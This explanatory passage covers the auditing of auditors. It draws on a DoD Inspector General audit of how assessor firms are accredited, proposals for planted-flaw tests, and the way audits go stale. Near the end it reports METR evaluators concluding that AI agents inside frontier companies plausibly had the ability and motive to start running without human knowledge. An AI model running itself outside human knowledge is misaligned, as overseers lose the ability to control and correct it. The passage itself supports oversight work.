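Official approval doesn't guarantee that an outside assessor is skilled. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how outside firms got permission to assess defence contractors under a Pentagon programme. The Pentagon has since suspended the programme's outside assessments. Firms had to meet twelve requirements, but the accreditation body approved all eleven firms in the audit without adequately checking that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality-control lead. For four of them,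 it hadn't verified that the quality-control lead was certified.

The Pentagon had no process for catching these lapses, and five of the audit's ten recommendations were unresolved when it came out. Because of the gaps the auditors found in the paperwork and the checking, a contractor's certificate could have come from people whose qualifications nobody had confirmed, though the gaps don't prove that the firms did bad assessments.

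One remedy in *Frontier AI Auditing* is a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. Such a body could test each audit firm with planted flaws, which would replace the invented 30% in the opening example with something closer to a measurement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. (Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.)

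#### Audits go out of date

METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later. AI companies change their models and software constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose that a failed attack has raised a reader's estimate to 56%, and that each month there is a 5% chance that new software, a new employee or a new attack technique opens a way in. If nobody finds and closes it, the estimate after a year is

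0.56 × 0.95¹² ≈ 30%

which is where the reader started.

Auditing more often helps, but a full audit takes too long to repeat every week. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep audits of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, such as system settings. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Each audit would also list its assumptions and expire automatically when one stopped being true.

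Outsiders have begun assessing several companies at once, which makes it easier to repeat an assessment on a schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. In a similar assessment of security, the same outside team could attack each company's systems every few months using the newest available model. If a company refused the next test, the team could withdraw its last favourable result.
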